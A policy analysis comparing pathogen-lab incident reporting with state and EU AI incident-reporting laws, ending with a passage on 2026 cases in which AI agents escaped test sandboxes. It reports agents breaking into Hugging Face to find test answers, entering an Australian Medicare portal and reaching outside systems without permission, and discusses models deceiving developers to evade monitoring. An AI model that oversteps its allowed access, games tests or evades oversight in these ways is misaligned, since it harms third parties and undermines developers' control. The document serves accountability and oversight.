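The rule for inspection reports is narrower, and a court has enforced its limits. In 2014 news reports revealed widespread violations at a University of Hawaii laboratory. The Civil Beat Law Center, a local watchdog group, asked the CDC for the inspection report and a related letter. The CDC refused to release either, then produced redacted versions after the group sued. The CDC had blacked out the university's name, although the university's website gave the laboratory's location and the agents studied there. During the appeal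 the CDC discovered that it had already sent the list of violations, unredacted, to someone else.

Judge Berzon (2019), in *Civil Beat Law Ctr. v. CDC*, held that the CDC must justify each such redaction case by case. She relied partly on a statement by Billy Tauzin, the act's chief architect in the House, that the rule for inspection reports aimed at "a fair balance between public accountability and security". Civil Beat's *Court Rejects Feds Withholding Of Info In UH Biolab Inspection Report* (2019) calls the ruling the first on this exemption. The ruling does not open theft, loss and release notifications, because the law protects those unconditionally. The public may therefore be able to read an inspector's criticism of a named laboratory but not the laboratory's account of an accident.

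### What became public anyway

In 2007 the Bush administration refused the Associated Press's (AP) request for the notifications, citing the risk that terrorists would locate stockpiles and learn who handled them. The AP obtained reports anyway and counted more than 100 accidents and missing shipments since 2003, at 44 laboratories in 24 states, in a review published in Claims Journal as *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*. The CDC's fact sheet for that week's congressional hearing listed three confirmed releases.

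The AP also described individual accidents, which the totals cannot do:

- At an Army facility in Maryland in 2004, a mouse kicked a syringe and the needle grazed a worker, exposing her to Ebola. She went into isolation and did not fall ill.
- In Rockville, Maryland, a ferret infected with bird flu bit a technician's thumb. He or she spent five days in quarantine at home, wearing a mask to protect others.
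- At a CDC laboratory in Colorado in 2004, a worker in a lab coat and gloves used tweezers to clear up broken vials of an encephalitis virus that staff are supposed to handle in pressure suits.
- At Georgia's public health laboratory, a worker handled *Brucella* without high-level precautions and became feverish months later. The laboratory's report defended her as "a good laboratorian".

A yearly total would count all of these as releases, along with a spill that nobody touched. The Colorado accident also shows that the CDC receives reports about its own laboratories, a conflict of interest that does not appear in the totals. The AP's account has gaps too. The Colorado report did not record whether the worker became ill, and the report on an Albuquerque employee bitten by a monkey with plague mentioned only a referral to a doctor.

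The reports to Congress, which also became public through requests, do not name the laboratories. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses and Violations at U.S. Biosafety Laboratories* summarizes the causes of release in three of these reports.

| Cause of release | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 138 | 140 | 92 |
| Failure of protective equipment | 22 | 21 | 13 |
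| Equipment or mechanical failure | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| Needlestick or similar exposure | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Spill | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Escaped animal | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bite or scratch | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Release reports received | 193 | 219 | 158 |

The causes for 2020 add up to 164, so the departments may have listed more than one cause for some releases. Total releases fell by 61 between 2019 and 2020. Those attributed to work outside safety cabinets fell by 48, while needlesticks did not fall. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that laboratories in general had become safer in 2020, but most of the drop was in a kind of accident typical of hospital and diagnostic laboratories. The FBI found no sign of a crime in any of the 34 losses reported over the three years.

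In 2015 *USA Today* largely avoided the federal bar on disclosure by asking laboratories for their incident reports and biosafety committee minutes, often under state open records laws. Its reporters described accidents at named institutions and found that regulators had sanctioned laboratories but refused to identify them. Committee minutes can be especially useful because they may include incidents that an institution discussed but decided not to report, which federal totals cannot include.

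### The inspectors general's hotlines

The inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments each run a confidential system through which anyone can report safety or security concerns about select agents. The regulations require entities to give staff the contact details. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the two offices have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, and one in 2024. Five reports a year would be about one for every 1,800 people approved to handle select agents.

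The only report in 2024 went to the agriculture department's inspector general. APHIS told the CDC about it, because both regulated the entity, and the CDC passed it to the health department's inspector general. The inspectors general ask the program to assess whether each report reveals a breach of the rules. A caller can remain anonymous, but the complaint usually reaches the regulator, and in a small laboratory colleagues may be able to guess from the details who called.

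So few calls could mean that workers have few concerns, that they take them to their own safety staff, or that they don't trust the hotline. Whatever the reason, the hotlines provide very little outside checking of what entities report.

Secrecy also makes the hotlines less useful. The Texas A&M researcher who caught brucellosis told her university and could reasonably have assumed that it would tell the CDC. A worker in her position can't check whether her employer filed a report, so she may never learn that she has a reason to call a hotline.

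### How aviation limits punishment

Aviation has combined confidentiality with limits on punishment since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

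The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details, returns the identification slip to the reporter as proof of filing, and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew all use the system voluntarily.

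A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

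EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, is closer to the select agent rules because it makes some reports compulsory. Pilots, engineers, controllers and others must report listed events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which forwards them to the national authority. Names stay out of the national database. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalize staff for reporting. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk.

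| Protection | Select agent program | NASA's system | EU aviation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Yes, for the whole report | Accounts published without identities | Yes, with yearly safety reviews |
| Anonymity towards the regulator | No | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | Partial |
| Immunity from penalty | No | For inadvertent violations | For unintentional breaches known only from the report |
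| Protection of the employee | None specific to the program | Indirect, since the employer doesn't learn the name | Yes |

The clearest evidence that such protections increase reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 it made reports by aviation staff confidential and exempt from punishment. Danish air traffic control received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. But Denmark also made reporting compulsory and introduced fines for failing to report, so the increase can't be attributed to the protections alone. Reports to NASA's system grew from roughly 5,000 a year in its early period to around 100,000, although online filing and airlines' own reporting schemes account for some of that growth.

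More reports do not necessarily give a better estimate of how common a problem is. NASA warns that its aviation database can't show this, because people choose whether to report and some have more reason to than others. A pilot who fears that a controller noticed a mistake may file mainly for the immunity. Immunity probably leads people to report more of the incidents they notice, but it can also increase the number of trivial reports. NASA accepts this because it uses the reports to find hazards such as a confusing chart, and a few detailed descriptions may be enough to do that.

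### Does secrecy buy candour?

The select agent program has never operated without secrecy, since Congress backdated the protection to 1996, so there is no clean test of whether secrecy makes labs more willing to report. Texas A&M hid an infection for a year while the secrecy rule was in force, which shows that secrecy isn't sufficient to ensure reporting. The university probably had most reason to fear the CDC, which suspended its research once it learned the facts.

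The publicity of 2007 provides a rough test of whether laboratories report openly because they expect secrecy. If they do, a large leak should make them more cautious. The AP counted 36 accidents and lost shipments from January to August 2007. The report to Congress lists 67 losses and releases for the whole year, which implies 31 in the last four months, or nearly eight a month compared with four and a half before. Release reports rose again in 2008. The two counts for 2007 may not follow the same rules, and growing awareness of the duty to report and the shutdown at Texas A&M may both have pushed the totals up. Still, there is no sign that the leak discouraged reporting, and laboratories may have feared being caught more than they feared the press.

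Entities also have some reason to distrust the secrecy, because it does not bind Congress. One entity complained of a leak after Congress had requested its inspection report. An entity's own reports can also count against it. In March 2021 the program suspended an entity's registration, according to one of the letters Judicial Watch obtained. The letter cited reports and notifications of inventory discrepancies from January 2019, late 2020 and January 2021 as evidence of "systemic noncompliance". After each one, the Responsible Official had given written assurance that staff had been retrained. The entity had to stop all work except a vial-by-vial inventory and complete its corrections by August.

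The suspension was probably justified, because a regulator should act when it receives the same report three times. But a Responsible Official who reads the letter could conclude that it is safe to report a first discrepancy but not a third. An entity that quietly corrected its inventory might have kept its registration, unless an inspector noticed. Failing to report is also risky. A month earlier, APHIS had suspended a registration after an inspection found failures in several areas, including the rule on theft, loss and release.

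Formal punishment is rare. Since 2015 the program has referred between zero and seven entities a year to the investigators who can seek fines. The regulator would therefore give up little by promising not to refer entities for honest mistakes they report promptly, and the promise would address the fear of punishment, which secrecy does not remove. The promise would need the aviation exceptions. Without them, Texas A&M could have reported its infection and claimed immunity for an unauthorized experiment.

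### The case for publication

Secrecy protects the regulator as well as the laboratory. If the CDC handles a report badly, or misclassifies accidents in its own laboratories, few outsiders can find out. Berzon made a related point in response to the CDC's suggestion, at the hearing, that it might release the inspection reports of laboratories that passed. She said that the public interest in accountability is greatest when a report lists violations, and that the risk of someone finding the agents doesn't depend on whether the laboratory follows the rules.

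Publication could also make the count of accidents more complete. Only the program can now compare the list of reported accidents with what happened, and its inspectors rarely have evidence of an unreported needlestick. With a public list, a technician, a doctor or a union could notice that an accident was missing. This would make concealment riskier, which neither secrecy nor immunity does. A public list would probably have helped at Texas A&M, where the researcher, her doctors and the state laboratory all knew about the infection.

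If names were published, the laboratories that report most would look the most dangerous, and journalists might not explain that an institution with no reports could be more dangerous. Universities might respond by interpreting their duty to report more narrowly. The security argument for withholding names also has some force where the public doesn't know that a laboratory holds a particular agent, but it is weak for an institution that advertises its work. Tauzin made the same distinction in 2002.

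NASA's compromise of publishing the account without the identity would suit hospitals well, because hundreds of them could have had the same accident with an unlabelled *Francisella* culture. It would work less well for maximum-containment laboratories. Only eight entities have them, so a needlestick with Ebola could have happened in very few places. AI has the same problem, because few companies train frontier models and a description of the model or the attack might identify the developer. The details can also be dangerous in themselves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, reports that some of the 23 experts consulted warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A regulator could reduce both problems by waiting until the developer has fixed the weakness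 and then publishing the cause and consequences without the technical method.

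## What AI developers must already report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a government office, which must treat the reports as confidential. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice details the Act's reporting duty.

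The three state laws share most of their wording. New York passed a different version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The governor signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state columns below are based on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act.

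| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Which events | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Same definition | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
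| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
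| Who may see it | Exempt from public records law; officials may pass it to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | Exempt; the office may pass it to other government bodies | Exempt; officials may pass it on as in California | Officials under confidentiality rules |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymized summary from 1 January 2027 | Yearly summary from 1 January 2028 | Yearly summary, the first by 1 January 2029 | No yearly total required |
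| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up below that threshold that trains a frontier model must still report, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't.

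The state fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, or 3 percent.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from adding incident-reporting duties. In November, one of its sponsors released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026) and expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would send reports of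 major incidents to the Commerce Department and override some state reporting laws (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

A federal law could change the state figures even if the state laws stayed in force. All three state laws let a developer meet its state duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated that rule. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's total could fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

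Elsewhere, formal reporting is uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A critical safety incident, in all three state laws, is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury
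- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

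SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of its weights unless someone dies or is hurt as a result. One could read the injury condition as applying only to exfiltration, the last item in its list, which would make mere access reportable. But then a developer would have to report a hacker who looked at the weights and not one who took them without injuring anyone, which can't be what the legislature meant. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes that three of SB 53's four incident categories require actual harm.

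Suppose thieves copy a model on 1 March. A criminal gang uses it to attack a hospital's computers, a patient dies on 1 September, and on 1 October investigators show the developer that the gang used the stolen model. California would require a report by 16 October, more than seven months after the theft. New York and Illinois would require one by 4 October. If nobody traced the attack to the stolen model, the developer would never have to report the theft.

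Under the select agent rules, a laboratory may not wait until someone catches plague to report missing plague bacteria. It must report the loss even if it recovers the material, such as a sealed vial found in a neighbouring box two days later. By contrast, California would not require a developer to report that its model weights had been on a stranger's laptop for two days if it got the laptop back.

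In the formula R = N × d × c + T, the definition reduces N, the number of events that count, before anyone decides whether to be candid. It also makes the reports less useful, because the police would already know about a death in a hospital attack. Arnold and Llerena likewise object that reports of mass harm give the government little information it would not get anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A company could hardly deny that a theft of weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars involved a loss of property, although a lawyer might argue that the theft must lead to some further loss. This definition only determines which employees the act protects, and does not add to what the company must report. The protected employees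 are those whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents.

Those employees may tell the Attorney General about a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A developer does not violate the act merely by failing to report a theft that injured nobody. An employee could still have grounds to report it, because each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights, and failing to follow that framework violates the act.

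### Deception and loss of control

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. The rules for pathogens have no counterpart, because pathogens can't deceive the people who handle them. Developers must report an incident in this category only if it meets all the conditions. An AI agent that openly left its test environment would not meet them, nor would one that disabled its monitoring during a test of whether it would do so.

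The hardest condition to judge is whether the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgement first, and probably has to investigate for some time to do so. Arnold and Llerena think it is backwards to make a company establish these facts before it has to report, since reports are meant to bring them out. They conclude that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arguably fell outside the definition. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the gap a mistake.

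Select agent laboratories are advised to report when in doubt, and New York and Illinois come a little closer to that approach than California does. Their 72-hour deadline can begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California's 15-day deadline begins when the developer discovers one. But the developer must still have reason to believe that the incident meets the definition, so an event that is only worrying does not start the 72 hours.

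None of the laws defines loss of control. Because an event must also involve death or injury to be reportable, the missing definition will matter in few cases.

States may also learn of some less serious events from the summaries that large developers must send each state office, normally every three months. These summaries cover any assessments the developers make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company that had caught an agent evading its monitoring might mention this in the next summary, but the laws don't require the summaries to list incidents.

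The text of California's law may change. The reporting section in Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of the state code matches the act as signed. In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments that would expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Europe's wider duty

The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences. These are death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A theft of model weights would not obviously qualify before anyone used the stolen copy, unless the theft itself counted as serious harm to property.

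The code of practice goes further, with signatories promising an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether a person or the model itself copies them. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. While the incident continues, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and it submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

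On paper, this is the closest equivalent to the select agent rule on theft. The code is voluntary, though, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but could argue that it does not cover a theft that causes no harm.

### What the report contains and who reads it

The state reporting forms have four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They have no fields for how the developer found out, how long the problem lasted, the root cause or the corrective action, and they collect less information than Form 3 does about a laboratory needlestick.

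New York's law authorizes the new office to consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. California gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over the form's contents and no power to inspect developers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might find an incident that the company did not report.

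California's reports are exempt from its public records law because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. As with the select agent reports, the stated reason was to protect security rather than to encourage candid reporting.

AI incidents may be kept more secret than select agent incidents. Most frontier developers are private companies, so nobody can get their internal files through public records requests, as the Sunshine Project did with Texas A&M's. But the state laws let anyone report a critical safety incident. A company attacked by an AI agent could file its own account, and the state could compare it with the developer's report. The state offices may review reports from the public but don't have to.

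None of the three state laws grants immunity for violations that a report reveals. This puts developers in much the same position as Texas A&M, because reporting an incident may show that a developer did not follow its own safety framework, and that violation carries the same maximum fine as failing to report.

California and Illinois do more for employees than the select agent program does. They forbid retaliation against staff who disclose serious dangers or violations, but only if managing these risks is part of their job. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. A worker in the Texas A&M researcher's position would at least hear whether her employer had acted on her report. New York's act has no such provisions.

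The first official figures on this are due on 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a report with anonymized and aggregated information. The report is then due every year. In August 2026, the state's register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing for that date. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the report could contain little more than a number, which may well be zero given the definition.

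California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not extend to the definition of "critical safety incident". The yearly reports in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to the law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the final Illinois act contains this requirement.

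New York and Illinois will at least publish enough to calculate a denominator for incident rates. Both states require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and must publish a list of those that have filed. These lists will let anyone count developer-years, much as the select agent program's annual report lets them count entity-years.

### Theft, loss and release of a model

The select agent categories can apply to AI with some adjustment. The table shows how each set of rules would treat five hypothetical events in which nobody is hurt.

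| Event | Select agent equivalent | State AI laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | Theft: immediate notice | Not reportable | Report within five days |
| An engineer copies the weights to a personal drive, and police recover it | Theft: immediate notice | Not reportable | Probably within five days |
| Nobody can account for a backup copy | Loss: immediate notice | Not reportable | Probably not, unless the company suspects a breach |
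| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's server | Release: immediate notice | Only if the deception category applies | Probably within five days |
| An agent tries to leave, and the barrier holds | Not reportable | Only if the deception category applies | Not reportable |

Theft is the closest match. An outsider stealing model weights has to move a very large file out of the company's network, which security staff may notice. Engineers copy weights between servers as part of their job, so theft by an insider can look like ordinary work until the last step. Laboratories have the same difficulty detecting theft by insiders.

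The analogy breaks down when stolen material is recovered. If police find a stolen vial with its seal intact, the laboratory can be fairly confident that it has everything back. A seized drive proves only that one copy has been found, because the thief could have made others without leaving a trace on it. The duty to report a theft even after recovery therefore suits weights better than vials. Weights, unlike vials, also face the risk that someone secretly alters them without taking anything, for example to make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The state laws do list modification, but with the same requirement that it result in death or injury.

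Loss is a much weaker match because the state laws don't require developers to keep an inventory of their weights, as laboratories must for their vials. Without an inventory, a company can't discover that a copy is missing, and an inspector would have nothing to check.

An inventory would also be harder to keep, because computers create and delete copies all day, for instance when a company starts more servers to handle demand. An unexplained log entry would usually mean that a program had crashed before it recorded a deletion. Record-keeping errors already account for a high share of select agent loss reports, and their share would probably be higher still for AI. The number of reported losses would therefore be a poor measure of danger. A loss rule might be worth having mainly because it would force companies to keep good logs, which would also help them notice thefts.

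The release category seems to fit AI well, with the sandbox (the closed computing environment in which developers test a model) in place of the safety cabinet. The select agent program's distinction between a leak that stays inside the cabinet and one that gets out also carries over. A blocked escape attempt would not be reportable, but an AI agent reaching an outside system would be, whether or not it did any damage. This threshold is far lower than death or bodily injury and much clearer than deception.

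A safety cabinet is a physical barrier, but an AI developer decides what its agents may do and can change those limits. Many agents have internet access because their work requires it. A company that gave its agents very broad permissions would record few releases, while one that confined them tightly would record more, even though its agents might be safer. To compare the companies, a regulator would need to know what each agent was allowed to do.

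An escaped agent's weights usually stay on the developer's servers while it acts on other machines through a network connection. The developer can therefore switch it off, which nobody can do to a virus. It may be harder to undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as stealing passwords or leaving software running on someone else's computer. If a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, the event would be both a theft and a release.

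The largest difference is occupational exposure, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. Exposures made up most of the releases that laboratories reported in 2024. The largest part of the select agent data is therefore the least useful to an AI regulator for estimating how often incidents will occur, though it is still useful evidence on how people report.

### Voluntary routes

Developers can also share information voluntarily. The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about frontier AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in the information-sharing pilot.

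The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), threats of unauthorized access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that caught someone trying to steal its weights could warn its competitors about the attacker's methods without waiting for an injury. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or testing their own models. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures.

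The Forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators, arguing that companies would tell each other less if warning a competitor also triggered a duty to report. It also thinks near misses and other minor events usually belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would bury the serious reports. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have the same interest in a narrow definition as the universities that objected to reporting every torn glove. The concern about too many reports is weaker for a handful of developers than for hospitals and laboratories across the country.

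Sharing among competitors may well prevent thefts, which a yearly total cannot do. But outsiders cannot learn from it how often thefts happen, because members have no duty to share every incident and the Forum does not publish a count. If near misses go only through this channel, regulators will know least about the most frequent events.

Companies can also share information with government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. A developer may brief officials on a new threat or on a worrying result from its own tests, and the Forum describes such exchanges as informal and shaped by mutual agreement. A briefing probably gives government technical staff a better understanding of an incident than California's four fields would. But the company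 chooses what to mention, and a briefing does not count toward any state's yearly total unless the developer also files a report.

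## How AI incidents came to light in 2026

AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems several times in 2026, mostly during testing by developers or their contractors. By September Google had become at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the Russian news site The Insider (*ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*). As far as the public record shows, no reporting law brought any of these cases to light, so they are evidence of what companies disclose when the law leaves the choice largely to them.

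| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victim or a government | When the public learned | State reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Spring | Before September | Unclear | 4 September | None clear |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | None clear |
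| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | None clear |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | None clear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Disputed |
| Models from OpenAI and another lab overstep a UK government test | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | The government found it first | By 4 August | None clear |
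| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | Unclear | By 25 September | None clear |

The last column refers to the state laws, of which only California's was in force. The EU code of practice may have required reports of some of these events, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public.

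### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced and no internet access intended. The agents got online anyway, apparently guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous attacker had broken in, but did not know whose it was.

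OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the alert that started the company's investigation to 19 July. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and published the connection the next day. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was, and the hacking tests resumed a few days later. In a select agent laboratory, the Responsible Official should have heard about both events and could have connected them.

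OpenAI later stressed that it had disclosed the breach publicly "the very next day", in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is true if counted from the day it made the connection. But Hugging Face was already investigating and might well have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. The prompt disclosure is therefore only weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

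### The Medicare portal

On the morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read both public and non-public data. Nobody in the Australian government noticed. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated figures about medical services, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

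Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States, to the Australian date of the email gives 84, but that mixes two time zones.)

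OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It could reasonably attribute the first delay to the vast number of records it had to search, but the second was a choice, or at least the result of a slow process. A laboratory that finds a vial of plague bacteria missing has about 24 hours to tell the regulator, even if it still doesn't know what happened.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He said an investigation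 would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The messages show officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

A reporting law could have removed some of this delay by naming an office to contact. American laboratories that handle select agents know which agency to notify and how, and the agency expects their reports. OpenAI had to look for an address, and the one it found was intended for people the recipient did not know.

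### Incidents in other people's tests

Developers do not always run the tests in which their models misbehave. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two cases that outside testers had found. In the first, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models on simulated networks with live internet access. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another, unnamed lab. The institute spotted the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after spotting the activity, which is twice the 72 hours that New York will allow a developer from 2027.

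In the second case, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website. The site happened to have the same address as a fictional target, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The affected parties were notified, but Irregular had not finished its audit when OpenAI published its account.

Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents with other labs' models in the same test environment. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Anthropic's case may have been among the incidents Irregular reported. If it was, Irregular's notice may have started the disclosure, rather than Anthropic's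 monitoring.

In California, the duty to report an AI incident falls on whoever trained the model. A testing firm that sees an AI agent enter someone else's server may report it to the state but doesn't have to, so the developer's report depends on what the firm tells the developer. The select agent rules instead require whoever had the accident to report it.

The Gemini case shows that a company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't necessarily mean they had had none. Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report. Meta also later admitted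 that its AI systems had broken into places they shouldn't have.

### Who spoke first

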